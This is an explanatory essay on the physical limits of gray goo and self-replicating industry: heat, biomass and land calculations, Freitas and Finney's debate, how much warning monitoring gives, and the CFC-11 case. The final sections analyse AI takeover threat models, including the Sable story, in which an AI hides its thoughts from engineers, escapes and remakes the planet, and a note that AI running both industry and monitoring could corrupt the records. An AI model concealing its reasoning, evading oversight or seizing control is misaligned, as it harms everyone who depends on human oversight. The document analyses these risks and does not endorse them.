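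Collectors around the Sun would dim Earth without adding heat to it. If they were spread evenly inside Earth's orbit and caught 1% of the Sun's output, Earth would lose about 1% of its sunlight. But 1% of the Sun's output is 200 billion times the power people now use, so reaching it would take more than 37 doublings of today's energy use. The collectors would also need so much material that the industry would have to mine Mercury or the asteroids to build them.

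## Consuming living matter and covering the land

Plants need land as well as sunlight, and an industry could take that land or use the plants themselves as raw material. Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo estimated in 2018 that all living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, roughly 60% as much as the air. If carbon is 23% of their weight, living things weigh about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ kilograms in total, which is as much material as humanity now digs up and harvests every 23 years.

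### Drexler's warning and Freitas's reply

Drexler's *Engines of Creation* described two ways self-copying machines might overrun the living world. Artificial "plants" with leaves as efficient as solar cells could displace real ones and fill the biosphere "with an inedible foliage". Artificial "bacteria" that could digest anything might drift like pollen and consume everything alive within days. The second danger became famous as "gray goo". Freitas preferred the term ecophagy for the consumption of living matter by machines that turn it into copies of themselves.

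He thought carbon-based machines would depend on living matter because rock contains only 0.03% carbon and almost no usable energy. He put the mass of living matter at 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, about twice the modern estimate. He then considered what might slow the machines down.

He began with replication time. The smallest machine he considered plausible has about 70 million atoms and weighs 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms. Drexler had designed a molecular arm that could place about a million molecules per second, so a machine with two such arms might copy itself in about 100 seconds. The carbon in living things would be enough for 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of machines, or 7 × 10³² times the mass of the first one. If every new part starts working immediately, the growth takes the replication time multiplied by the natural logarithm of the increase in mass, as with gray dust. That logarithm is 76, so the growth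 would take 7,600 seconds, a little over two hours. The same growth takes 109 doublings, or 27 to 36 hours at the pace of the fastest bacteria. If replication speed were the only limit, Drexler's "days" would be reasonable.

Machines also have to reach the living matter they consume. Like gray dust, they would need about a month to drift around the world from a single starting point. The time falls with the square root of the number of starting points, so a hundred of them, evenly spread, would cut it to a tenth. Machines that spread only by contact would be much slower. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) explains that machines in the middle of a colony run out of room, so only those at its edge can keep copying themselves. The colony's area then grows with the square of time instead of exponentially. If its edge advanced a millimetre a second, the colony would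 need more than 600 years to cover the planet.

Scarce elements are another obstacle. The machine parts that Freitas examined are 4 to 8% sulfur, while the human body, which he used to represent living things, contains only 0.2%. He estimated that a shortage of sulfur could make replication up to 41 times slower, stretching two hours to about three and a half days. The shortage could also stop growth altogether, because all the sulfur in living things would supply machines weighing only 2.5 to 5% as much as the living matter. Any more sulfur would have to come from soil, rock or seawater. Better designs might need less sulfur, but even iron, a far more common element, limits the growth of algae in parts of the open ocean.

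Finally, living things grow back. Freitas estimated that machines would have to remove 0.4% to 10% of all living matter each year to outpace this regrowth. The upper figure rises to about 20% if the modern estimate of total biomass is right.

### The heat limit

Freitas considered waste heat more restrictive than dispersal or scarce materials. If the machines worked too fast, they would cook their food or burn it. He chose a maximum temperature for Earth's surface and rearranged the energy balance to find how much heat the machines could release:

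P = 4πR²εσT⁴ − P☉

P is the heat the machines may release, R is Earth's radius and T is the maximum temperature. The surface's emissivity, ε, measures how well it radiates, and Freitas set it at 0.97. P☉ is incoming sunlight, 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts. With no machines at all, the formula gives a surface temperature of 281 kelvin, or 8 °C. The minimum time to convert a mass M of living matter is then

t = EM/P

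where E is the energy the machines use per kilogram. Freitas took Drexler's estimate of 100 megajoules per kilogram for machines that nobody had designed to save energy. Letting the surface warm by 4 °C, to 285 kelvin, allows 9.7 petawatts. At that rate, converting 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms takes about 20 months.

The table repeats the calculation with the modern estimate of living matter and with more efficient machines.

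| Maximum temperature | Heat allowed | 100 MJ/kg, Freitas's biomass | 100 MJ/kg, modern biomass | 10 MJ/kg, modern biomass | 0.1 MJ/kg, modern biomass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 285 K (12 °C) | 9.7 petawatts | 20 months | 9 months | 4 weeks | 7 hours |
| 300 K (27 °C) | 52 petawatts | 16 weeks | 8 weeks | 5 days | 77 minutes |
| 320 K (47 °C) | 119 petawatts | 7 weeks | 3 weeks | 2 days | 34 minutes |
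| 373 K (100 °C) | 367 petawatts | 16 days | 8 days | 18 hours | 11 minutes |

Fast machines would reach the heat limit early. If they replicated every 100 seconds and released 100 megajoules for each kilogram they built, and the maximum temperature were 300 kelvin, they would reach the limit at a total mass of only 5 × 10¹⁰ kilograms, or 0.001% of Freitas's biomass. A single machine could multiply to that mass in under two hours. Converting the rest of the biomass would take about 17 more doublings, but the heat limit would let the machines add mass only at a constant rate, so each doubling would take twice as long as the one before.

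Freitas calculated that these last 17 doublings would take about seven months. That is nearly double the correct figure of just under four months, because he assigned the heat from converting all the living matter to the final doubling, which converts only half of it. With the modern biomass, the correct figure is eight weeks. His 20-month figure doesn't have this error, because it counts the heat only once.

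Halving the biomass would save freely doubling machines only about 70 seconds, but it halves the time once heat sets the pace.

At 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, which Drexler thought possible in theory, heat would hardly slow the machines. Starting from a single machine, with replication every 100 seconds and a maximum temperature of 300 kelvin, they would convert everything in a little over three hours, ignoring travel. Freitas knew of no design that came close to this efficiency. Chemistry also makes it difficult to achieve, because turning sugar into solid carbon and water releases about 1.4 megajoules per kilogram of living matter, 14 times the assumed total. The machines would have to store most of that energy. If they released it as heat, the conversion would take at least about 18 hours at 300 kelvin.

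### Checking the physics

Freitas ignored the greenhouse effect when he calculated these times, although he noted that it would amplify the heating. Under the linear rule for waste heat, 9.7 petawatts would eventually warm the planet by about 15 °C, rather than his 4 °C. His formula also gives the final temperature and ignores the years the ocean takes to reach it. The top 70 metres of the ocean would warm by about 4 °C during his 20 months, so the two simplifications cancel.

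They don't cancel in faster scenarios. Converting the modern biomass at 100 megajoules per kilogram would release 2.4 × 10²³ joules, which could warm the top 70 metres of the sea by only 2.4 °C even if none of it escaped. Local heating would be the problem on land, where most living matter is. If the conversion took five days, each square metre of land would give off about 3,700 watts, nearly four times the strength of the noon sun. Ground that could lose heat only by radiation would reach about 240 °C, hot enough to set wood alight. At 100 megajoules per kilogram, the conversion would therefore have to take longer than Drexler's "days". At 10 megajoules per kilogram, the heat would be only 370 watts per square metre, and plants already withstand stronger sunlight than that for hours.

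Energy supply may be a tighter limit than heat. Burning a kilogram of living matter releases about 9 megajoules, so machines that used 100 megajoules per kilogram would need 11 times the energy released by burning it. Freitas acknowledged that chemical energy alone might not be enough to finish the conversion. The remaining energy would probably have to come from sunlight. Collecting it at the land-solar ceiling of 6 petawatts would take about 14 months, longer than the heat limit requires at any temperature in the table.

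Both limits loosen if the 100 megajoules applies only to finished machines, as in Drexler's original estimate. Freitas expected the machines to weigh at most 23% as much as the living matter they consumed, so the energy and heat would fall by more than three-quarters, and the nine months in the table would become about two months.

People would also be in danger long before the machines had consumed all living matter. Crops contain about 10 billion tonnes of carbon, less than 2% of the total in living things. Even at the slowest rate in the table, machines could release the heat from converting all of it in about five days, so the heat limit protects the food supply much less than it protects forests.

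### Finney's objection

Hal Finney, a programmer known for his work on encryption, criticised the 20-month figure soon after it appeared. *Freitas on Gray Goo* (Finney, 2000) calls it absurd to assume that the machines had to escape notice until they had taken over the biosphere, because people would notice the loss of New York before they noticed 4 °C of warming. He is right that 4 °C is not a physical limit, since machines that don't need to stay hidden can run as hot as they and their food can withstand.

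Finney also thought 100 megajoules per kilogram was too high for an attacker trying to limit its heat. He pointed out that Freitas's own figure for plants was 38, and calculated that using 10 megajoules would cut the time from seven months to about three weeks. Removing the double counting and using the modern biomass figure would reduce it to five days.

The comparison with plants is misleading, because 38 megajoules per kilogram of carbon is roughly the energy stored in the sugar plants make. Plants waste far more energy than that, since they store only around 1% of the light that reaches them. Bacteria are a better guide, and when they grow on sugar they give off roughly 10 megajoules of heat per kilogram of new cells (dry weight). Finney's figure is therefore reasonable, though a machine that had to digest wood and build diamond would probably release more.

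Finney was less careful in warning that the biosphere might be consumed in as little as 76 seconds. That figure assumes machines that copy themselves in one second, which Freitas considered probably unachievable. But Finney was right in his main point, that the 20-month figure is a loose engineering bound because it depends on a particular design and temperature. He also noticed that the defences Freitas imagined were far more advanced than the threat. They would inspect every plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth about once a year, while the attackers could not match the efficiency Freitas gave for plants.

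### Whether anyone could build such machines

Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, called the scenario he had once warned about "an obsolete distraction". He still held that physical law allowed runaway replication, but he argued that nobody would have a reason to do the difficult engineering, because factories with molecular-scale parts could make the same products more simply without copying themselves in the wild. He worried more about deliberate uses of the technology, especially in military competition.

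The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, quoted by Freitas and Merkle, saw no risk of such machines arising by accident. It said a single tiny device would have to move around, protect itself from chemicals and ultraviolet light, carry its own instructions, break down varied food and build copies of itself. But the Center pointed to computer viruses as evidence that some people, even without an incentive, cannot resist the challenge of releasing something that copies itself. Freitas and Merkle wanted governments to ban the most dangerous designs and allow safer ones, and Freitas (2006) took the same position in *Molecular Manufacturing*. GiveWell, in *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, likewise concluded that someone would have to design the machines deliberately, and was highly uncertain whether this was possible.

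Chemistry gives stronger grounds for doubt. bhauth (2023) argues in *grey goo is unlikely* that machines would struggle to outdo living cells because the reactions they need require flexible molecules working in water, even if rigid arms placed atoms one at a time. The post adds that diamond would be especially awkward, since no known low-temperature process can take its carbon atoms apart again. Commenters replied that researchers had already simulated tools for placing carbon atoms, and that the post defined nanobots too strictly by requiring them to be superior to life. The second reply matters for the timetable because a replicator that merely matched bacteria could still multiply very quickly in rich food. But after billions of years of evolution, bacteria still cannot eat everything, and even a dead tree takes years to rot.

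Experiments have gone slowly. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, an essay by a computational physicist, traces a project that Freitas and Merkle led in the 2000s, hoping to have commercial factories with molecular-scale parts by 2030. Their only experimental partner, Philip Moriarty's team at the University of Nottingham, gave up on diamond after ten months, having produced only a few blurry images of its surface. The project never placed even a few carbon atoms on diamond. The essay takes its title from a scenario by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, in which a hostile AI invents such machines and uses them to kill everyone. A failed project with little funding is weak evidence about what a far more capable researcher could achieve. Drexler has since returned to the subject in *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, though he calls the article a heads-up and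 not a key part of his argument about AI.

### Land for an ordinary industry

Solar panels could also cover the land like Drexler's "inedible foliage", without any molecular machinery. Freitas considered a related case, machines that build themselves from rock and run on sunlight. If they covered all the land, they would collect about 6 petawatts, and their total mass would match his figure for the mass of living matter in 2.6 years, or the modern figure in 1.3 years. But plants would lose their light much earlier, because enough lightweight solar film to cover all land would weigh 1.5 × 10¹³ kilograms, less than 1% of the mass of all living things.

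Earth has 149 million square kilometres of land. According to the UN Food and Agriculture Organization, farmers use about 48 million, of which roughly 16 million is cropland and the rest pasture. Forests cover about 41 million and ice about 15 million.

The next table gives areas in millions of square kilometres, assuming that solar films supply all of an industry's energy at 40 watts per square metre. Satellite surveys show that mines already occupy about 0.1 million square kilometres. The table adds an equal area for factories and increases both areas in proportion to energy use, but these two assumptions are guesses.

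| Doublings | Energy use (terawatts) | Panels | Mines and factories | Total | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | Texas |
| 2 | 76 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 2.7 | Argentina |
| 4 | 300 | 7.6 | 3.2 | 11 | a little more than Canada |
| 5 | 610 | 15 | 6.4 | 22 | more than all cropland |
| 6 | 1,200 | 30 | 13 | 43 | about as much as all forests |
| 7 | 2,400 | 61 | 26 | 86 | all land except farms and ice |
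| 7.8 | 4,200 | 105 | 44 | 149 | all land |

Early growth takes little land, but the fifth doubling alone takes 11 million square kilometres. If the industry doubled every year, it would then be taking land about a hundred times as fast as people now clear forest. A little over a year before it filled all the land, the industry would still occupy less than half.

Today's solar farms deliver about 10 watts per square metre of site, partly because their panels stand in spaced rows. They would need more space, so the industry would reach each total about a year and a half sooner. Floating panels, deeper mines and taller factories would save land. A fusion-powered industry would need much less land, but it would face the limits on waste heat.

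Wild species would suffer before industry covered all the land. Ecologists often estimate that the number of species an area can support is roughly proportional to the fourth root of its size. By that rule, losing half of a habitat eventually eliminates about 16% of its species, and losing 90% eliminates about 44%. The rule is crude and is little help in estimating how long the extinctions take. Clearing the land would also release carbon. Plants hold about 450 billion tonnes of it, enough to raise carbon dioxide by some 210 parts per million if all of it reached the air.

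### Very large solar farms in climate models

Large solar farms would change the weather well before they covered a continent. In 2021, Zhengyao Lu and colleagues simulated solar farms across the Sahara. When panels covered 20% of the desert, the planet warmed by 0.16 °C and the desert by about 1.5 °C. At 50% coverage, the planet warmed by 0.39 °C and the desert by 2.5 °C. A rough estimate, which assumes that each square metre of desert panels absorbs 50 extra watts, gives similar global warming of 0.14 °C at 20% coverage and 0.34 °C at 50%.

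The changes in rainfall could matter more for food. In the simulations, the warmer desert drew in moist air and received more rain, while the Amazon became drier. Yan Li and colleagues had earlier simulated covering the Sahara with wind turbines and solar panels, and found that rainfall there roughly doubled and vegetation spread. The added plants darken the ground further, which strengthens the effect.

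The result depends on how efficient the panels are. Aixue Hu and colleagues found in 2016 that very efficient panels could cool a desert by carrying energy away as electricity, which then warmed the cities that used it. None of these models can reliably forecast the effect on a particular farming region, but they suggest that solar power could disrupt harvests after only two or three doublings. Lightweight films covering 20% of the Sahara would supply about four times present energy use. If every desert and other barren area absorbed an extra 50 watts per square metre, the planet would eventually warm by about 2 °C.

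### When food would run short

Mike Berners-Lee and colleagues estimated in 2018 that farmers grow nearly 6,000 kilocalories of edible crops per person per day, about two and a half times what people need. Animals eat much of it, and some becomes fuel or goes to waste. In principle, half of today's cropland could feed everyone on a mostly plant-based diet. Losing more than half is therefore a reasonable threshold for when the food supply would fail from land use alone.

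The answer depends mainly on where the industry builds.

| Order in which industry takes land | Area taken when half the cropland is gone | Doublings | Doubling every year | Doubling every two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cropland first | 8 million km² | 3.5 | 3.5 years | 7 weeks |
| Evenly across all ice-free land | 67 million km² | 6.6 | 6.6 years | 13 weeks |
| Cropland last | 126 million km² | 7.5 | 7.5 years | 15 weeks |

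Builders would use some farmland early because it is flat and close to roads, but deserts have better sunlight and hardly any farms. If the economy's first doubling took four years, as existing production methods suggest, each figure in the yearly column would increase by three years. Poor people would go hungry much sooner than the table shows, because food prices would rise as soon as crops became scarce and richer people would keep buying meat.

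An industry this large could power indoor farms to replace the food it displaced. Feeding everyone takes about 0.9 terawatts of food energy. If indoor farms turned 1% of their electricity into food, they would need about 93 terawatts, less than 8% of what the industry would produce after six doublings. The crops would fill about 190,000 square kilometres of shelves under lamps using 500 watts per square metre, an area a little over 1% of today's cropland. The indoor farms would have to start producing before the fields disappeared, because grain stocks would run out within months.

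## How much warning measurements would give

Any countermeasure, such as replacing lost fields with indoor farms, could work only if people started it early enough. The time available is the warning window, from the first reliable detection of a change to the point at which it does grave harm.

### A formula for the window

Suppose that a change grows exponentially with a doubling time D. Instruments first detect it reliably at a level L, and it does grave harm at a level H. Getting from L to H takes log₂(H/L) doublings, so the warning window is

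W = D log₂(H/L)

| Detectable level as a share of the harmful level | Doublings | Doubling every year | Doubling every month | Doubling every hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3 | 3.3 years | 3.3 months | 3.3 hours |
| 1% | 6.6 | 6.6 years | 6.6 months | 6.6 hours |
| 0.1% | 10 | 10 years | 10 months | 10 hours |
| One millionth | 20 | 20 years | 20 months | 20 hours |

Slower growth adds more warning time than better instruments do. An instrument ten times as sensitive detects a change 3.3 doublings earlier, which is more than three years if the change doubles yearly but just over three hours if it doubles hourly.

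Any delay in collecting and publishing the data shortens the warning time. A month's delay hardly matters if the change doubles yearly, but if it doubles monthly, the change will have doubled again by the time the data appear. If it doubles hourly, the harm is done long before then. A ceiling on growth lengthens the warning time, because the rest of the change then proceeds at a constant rate.

Freitas's hypothetical gray dust doubles every 32 minutes. He thought instruments could detect it at 1% of full opacity, because those of his day could measure a 1% change in sunlight. That leaves 6.6 doublings, or three and a half hours, before full opacity. He also suggested that better versions of the dust monitors used in chip factories might detect a hundred-millionth of the full population. This millionfold improvement would lengthen the warning only to 14 hours. It would also require finding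 about five machines in each cubic metre of air, among the 20 million dust particles that Freitas gives for quiet countryside.

### What present networks can detect

The table compares the changes existing networks can detect with the levels that would be harmful, for several routes to planetary change. Natural variation usually obscures small changes more than instrument error does, so the "smallest clear change" is a rough estimate of what would stand out from natural variation.

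| Quantity | How often measured | Usual delay | Smallest clear change | Harmful change | Doublings between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide | Hourly at some stations, weekly at many more | A day to several months | 1 part per million in a year | A fall of 280 parts per million, to the limit for most plants | 8 |
| Oxygen | Every week or two at a few stations | Months | 0.001% of the supply | Loss of half the supply | 16 |
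| Long-lived industrial gases | Hourly to weekly | Months | 1 part per trillion | 11 parts per billion (300 million tonnes of CFC-115) | 13 |
| Earth's energy imbalance | Daily by satellite, every ten days by ocean floats | Weeks to months | 0.5 watts per square metre over a year | 13 watts per square metre | 5 |
| Average surface temperature | Daily | Days to weeks | 0.2 °C in a year | 10 °C | 6 |
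| Land use | Every few days, if skies are clear | Days to months | 10,000 square kilometres of new industry | Loss of 8 million square kilometres of cropland | 10 |

The energy imbalance gives the shortest warning. Half a watt per square metre is about 255 terawatts over the whole planet, so waste heat could grow to 13 times present energy use before it became noticeable. Satellite measurements would leave out the heat added by reactors, because they compare the sunlight Earth absorbs with the heat it emits. Floats that measure ocean temperature would still record the warming. A growing mismatch between the satellite and float measurements would suggest that some of the heat had not come from the Sun.

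Local heat is easier to find. Freitas recommended continuous infrared surveillance from geostationary satellites, and weather satellites now do much of this. Every 10 to 15 minutes, they scan the side of Earth facing them, although each pixel is a couple of kilometres or more across. Satellites in lower orbits can detect much smaller fires, and NASA publishes most of their detections within about three hours.

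Finding the source of a gas is harder than measuring its global average, because it requires stations downwind of the source. Few regions have them, according to *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021). The report lists only 20 ground stations in the global networks that measure CFC-11, and several take just one sample a week.

### Cuts and expansions in 2025 and 2026

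In its 2026 budget request, the White House proposed closing the research arm of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which measures carbon dioxide and dozens of industrial gases around the world. It also proposed ending two NASA missions that map carbon dioxide from orbit. Congress rejected most of these cuts in January 2026. The dispute matters beyond the United States because NASA also helps pay for AGAGE, the other main global network that measures industrial gases.

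Governments are expanding their monitoring of gases controlled by the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on the ozone layer. In June 2026 the treaty's fund for developing countries agreed to support pilot monitoring projects, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Enhancing the regional atmospheric monitoring of substances controlled by the Montreal Protocol* (2026). The plan identifies ten locations where stations would fill major gaps in monitoring, and gives priority to southern Asia, South-East Asia, southern Africa, the Middle East and part of South America. Brazil, South Africa and Viet Nam have expressed interest in hosting stations, and the European Union is funding a pilot at Bhola Island in Bangladesh that is on the Secretariat's list.

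A new station would start with about 6 months of twice-weekly air samples, and frequent automatic measurements might begin only after 6 to 24 months of data.

### The CFC-11 case

The need for more stations became clear when someone broke the treaty by producing CFC-11, a gas once widely used in insulating foam that both destroys ozone and traps heat. Countries had agreed to end production by 2010, and reported production had been close to zero since 2006. Old foam still leaked the gas, but scientists expected the leaks to shrink and the concentration in the air to fall faster.

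Instead the fall slowed. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that the concentration dropped by about 2.1 parts per trillion a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only 1.0 a year from mid-2015 to mid-2017. They estimated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%. That is enough to add roughly half a part per trillion each year to a concentration of about 230. The concentration never rose, so the only sign in the global average was that it fell more slowly than expected.

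To prove that people were making CFC-11 again, researchers had to rule out other causes. All three of NOAA's measurement systems recorded the slowdown, so a faulty instrument was unlikely. Leaks from old foam could explain it only if the share escaping each year had doubled over 15 years. Changes in the winds were harder to rule out, and Montzka and colleagues allowed that these might account for up to half of the apparent increase in emissions. But winds alone could not explain why the difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by 50%. After 2012, polluted air reaching Hawaii from eastern Asia also began to carry extra CFC-11. In a later talk, *The surprising case of CFC-11*, Montzka (2020) said that new analyses had lowered the estimate of the winds' share to less than 10%.

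| Date | Event | Time since the start of 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Global emissions begin to rise | – |
| November 2017 | Montzka and colleagues submit their paper | 4.9 years |
| May 2018 | The paper appears | 5.4 years |
| November 2018 | Treaty members request an investigation | 5.9 years |
| May 2019 | A second paper traces much of the increase to eastern China | 6.4 years |
| 2019 | Global emissions return to their earlier level | 6–7 years |
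| February 2021 | Two papers report the fall | 8.1 years |

The second paper, *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* by Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), used frequent measurements from South Korea and Japan. The researchers followed the winds backwards from each burst of polluted air and traced at least 40 to 60% of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Rigby told Inside Climate News (*Scientists Track a Banned Climate Pollutant's Mysterious Rise to East China*) that the region's extra emissions had the same climate effect as 35 million tons of carbon dioxide a year. People emit that much carbon dioxide in about seven hours. Monitoring can therefore detect very small changes, given enough time.

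One possible motive was commercial. Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* notes that restrictions on the first CFC substitutes began in 2013 and that some foam makers may not have wanted to switch to the next ones.

Emissions then fell surprisingly fast, from about 70,000 tonnes a year in the peak years to 52,000 in 2019, according to NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature* (2021). In eastern China they fell from about 15,000 tonnes a year to 5,000. No one has located the sources of the rest of the increase, because the stations needed to trace them do not exist.

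The warning probably did not cause the whole fall, because production in eastern China seems to have started falling during 2017 and 2018. Some of the decline may therefore have come before the first paper, and much of it before the second. Chinese inspectors visited 1,172 businesses and found ten offenders and 29.9 tonnes of the gas, a tiny amount compared with the thousands of tonnes reaching the air each year. Park, Prinn and Rigby (2021), in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, say only that timely reporting and action in China "perhaps" prevented a long delay in the ozone layer's recovery.

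The damage was small. Chipperfield and colleagues estimate that the extra emissions, 120,000 to 440,000 tonnes in total, will delay global ozone recovery by 0.4 to 1.3 years. But new foam made with the banned gas will keep leaking it for decades, which could lengthen the delay.

### From signal to response

The public warning came five years after CFC-11 emissions rose, but measurements would probably reveal a fast-growing industry sooner. The CFC-11 increase levelled off barely above the natural noise. If it had kept doubling every year, it would have been 16 times as large after four years and easy to detect.

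The institutional delays might not shrink in the same way. Peer review and publication took six months, and treaty members took another six to request an investigation. Roughly 18 months passed between the submission of the paper and the middle of 2019, when emissions were back to normal. If R is the time people need to respond, they can act before grave harm only if

D > R / log₂(H/L)

With R at 18 months, a response would come in time only if the industry's doubling time were longer than about one month for oxygen, two months for carbon dioxide and four months for the energy imbalance. A response as quick as the one to CFC-11 could therefore succeed against an industry that doubles every year. If the industry doubled every two weeks, the same response would come too late for every row of the table, unless a ceiling slowed the growth first. For example, removing half the oxygen by binding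 it to iron would still take decades because of the energy needed.

Eighteen months is only a rough guide. Governments would surely act faster in an obvious emergency, but CFC-11 was in some ways an easy case because a treaty already banned production, substitutes existed, and few people stood to gain from breaking the rules.

### Why industrial signs should appear first

An industry has to build its machines before they can change the air. Raising carbon dioxide by one part per million takes about a fifth of the carbon that fossil fuels now release in a year. Someone would have to mine, ship and burn that much extra coal, oil or gas. Energy statistics can show year-to-year changes of around 1%, so they should show the growth about four doublings before it is clear in air measurements.

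The difference is larger for waste heat. Adding 255 terawatts of heat with nuclear reactors would take about 85,000 large ones, nearly 200 times as many as now operate. People would notice the construction long before the heat was measurable in the planet's energy budget.

Construction would give further warning. If output doubles every year and a plant takes two years to build, the capacity under construction must be three times the capacity in operation. Satellites could photograph the sites, and orders for steel, transformers and mining equipment would rise even earlier. Faster growth would shorten this warning, since an industry that doubles every two weeks must also build its plants within days or weeks.

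The evidence so far supports this order for large industries. Data centres, including those that run AI, used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. They released far too little heat to affect the climate measurably, yet analysts were already tracking individual sites.

With CFC-11, scientists detected the extra emissions in the air first. Official reports showed almost no production, and reporters and a campaign group, the Environmental Investigation Agency, found factories using the gas only later. The extra emissions came to about 36 tonnes a day, which is very little for an industry of many small businesses. A few hundred million tonnes of potent greenhouse gas would be more than 20,000 times the yearly increase in CFC-11 emissions and would require a huge expansion of fluorine mining. Work on that scale would be much harder to hide, and Vermeer writes in Scientific American that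 an AI would need, among other things, to persuade people to help conceal it.

### Does every scenario permit early detection?

Freitas concluded that all the scenarios he examined appeared to "permit early detection by vigilant monitoring". His conclusion is convincing for machines that build themselves from rock and spread over land, because they would depend on sunlight and need years to match the mass of living things, and satellites photograph most land every few days.

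For machines that consume living matter, how much useful warning measurements would give depends on what people need to save. Freitas treated 4 °C of warming as roughly the threshold for immediate detection, but temperature records can now reveal far smaller changes. His fastest plausible machines copy themselves every 100 seconds, so they would go from 1% of the heat limit to the full limit in under eight minutes. Heat would then slow them down. Freitas calculated that, at a surface temperature of 27 °C and an energy use of 100 megajoules per kilogram, they would need about seven months to finish consuming all living matter. The corrected figure, using the modern estimate of biomass, is about eight weeks. Consuming a mass equal to all the world's crops would take about a day.

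Freitas overestimated how easily heat would reveal machines that feed on methane beneath the ocean. He calculated that 20,000 tonnes of them would release 0.005 watts per square metre, creating an easily detectable temperature difference of 1 °C across the bottom 100 metres of water. But he gives Earth's natural heat flow as 0.05 watts per square metre, which by the same calculation would produce a difference of 10 °C. The real ocean has no such difference, because moving water carries heat away much faster than his formula allows. There would therefore have to be far more machines before anyone could detect their heat. In addition, no network monitors temperature across the whole sea floor, and most ocean floats go no deeper than 2,000 metres.

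Gray dust is the hardest case for Freitas's conclusion. He proposed clearing it with defensive machines launched from a million sites, each carrying 88 kilograms of them. The machines would spread a fine net around the planet and sweep the air in about 24 hours, but dimming sunlight would give only three and a half hours of warning, and very sensitive dust monitors might give 14. Freitas pointed out that the dust would stop growing exponentially once it blocked the Sun, which would let the defenders catch up. He also sketched a sweep that would take 15 minutes but need 10,000 times as much net. For either sweep, people would have to build the defences in advance.

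If replication took longer, as it probably would, the warning time would increase in proportion. Dust that doubled once a day, as many ocean algae do, would take nearly a week to go from 1% of full opacity to 100%. That might be enough time to prepare for darkness, but not to invent a new kind of machine to prevent it.

Finney objected that Freitas treated detection as the hard part and defence as relatively easy. Freitas was optimistic because defenders could prepare ahead and because destroying a complex machine usually takes fewer resources than building one. Finney noted that people more often use this second argument to show that attackers have the advantage, since they only have to destroy what defenders must protect. He also thought the threat could do its full damage many times over before anyone had designed and deployed the proposed defences. His criticism is fair, because although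 Freitas showed that monitoring could detect most of his scenarios in principle, early detection is useful only if it leaves enough time to respond.

### Detection without a response

Instruments detect some changes only when more harm is already on the way. Temperature is one example, because thermal inertia delays warming. If industrial heat doubled every year, then by the time measured warming reached 0.2 °C, the machines would be releasing enough heat to cause about 0.9 °C if they kept running at that rate. Switching them off would stop that heat but would not remove greenhouse gases. Measuring power use and gas concentrations directly gives earlier warning than measuring surface temperature.

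People may also see a change clearly and allow it to continue. Scientists have measured carbon dioxide continuously since 1958, and fossil emissions have more than quadrupled in that time. An industrial explosion would bring cheaper goods and higher incomes in its early years, and competing countries would have reason to welcome it.

Under the ozone treaty, for example, lawful emissions may do more damage than illegal ones, yet they have prompted a slower response. The treaty exempts chemicals that factories use as raw materials for other products, on the assumption that only 0.5% of them escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) projects losses of 3.6% between 2024 and 2100 if nothing changes, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol,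 feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery* (2026). That could delay ozone recovery in the middle latitudes by 6 to 11 years, several times the delay from illegal CFC-11 emissions. Governments postponed decisions on these chemicals in November 2025, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025).

Monitoring may come to depend on the systems it is supposed to watch. AI could shorten the delays by analysing measurements as they arrive. But if the same systems ran the factories, the satellites and the analysis, a single fault or deliberate change could affect both the industry and the records of its activity. In the case of CFC-11, air samples that the producers did not control provided the evidence that official production figures were wrong. AGAGE's separate measurements then confirmed NOAA's finding, although they showed a slightly smaller increase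 in emissions.

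## What the limits imply for fast-takeoff catastrophes

Accounts of AI catastrophe usually involve two separate events, people losing control of the machines and the machines changing the planet. Limits on energy, heat and materials mostly affect the second. Because a warning helps only people who can still act on it, how much these limits matter depends on which event comes first and how much time passes between them.

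### The Sable story

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The Spectator's *Why we must pull the plug on superintelligence* retells the story of Sable, the AI in the book's second part. Sable runs on 200,000 chips in a data centre and hides its thoughts from its engineers. It escapes, gathers human followers, pays criminals, and sets up a laboratory in a remote barn. Once it no longer needs people, it builds factories for microscopic machines as strong as diamond. Solar cells darken the sky and crops fail. Fusion generators copy themselves every hour, the oceans boil, and Sable leaves for space.

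In a fast takeoff, people would lose control long before the sky darkened. The chips for the early steps need roughly 250 megawatts, about 0.001% of world energy use, so the size of Earth's reservoirs doesn't slow those steps. A machine could also think very fast. The Spectator reports that Yudkowsky and Soares believe one could do a thousand years of human thinking in a month.

The story ends with the ocean boiling. Doing that within a year would take about six million times present energy use. Generators that doubled every hour could grow from today's energy use to that level in 23 hours, and seawater holds enough fusion fuel, so no thermodynamic limit rules it out. The harder problem is engineering. If a generator takes 100 megajoules per kilogram to build, Freitas's figure for self-copying machines, it must produce about 28 kilowatts per kilogram to supply the energy for a copy within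 an hour. A large nuclear plant produces about 2 watts of electricity per kilogram of steel and concrete. The finished generators would weigh about 4 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, nearly twice as much as all living things, and the machines would have to mine and assemble half of that in the final hour.

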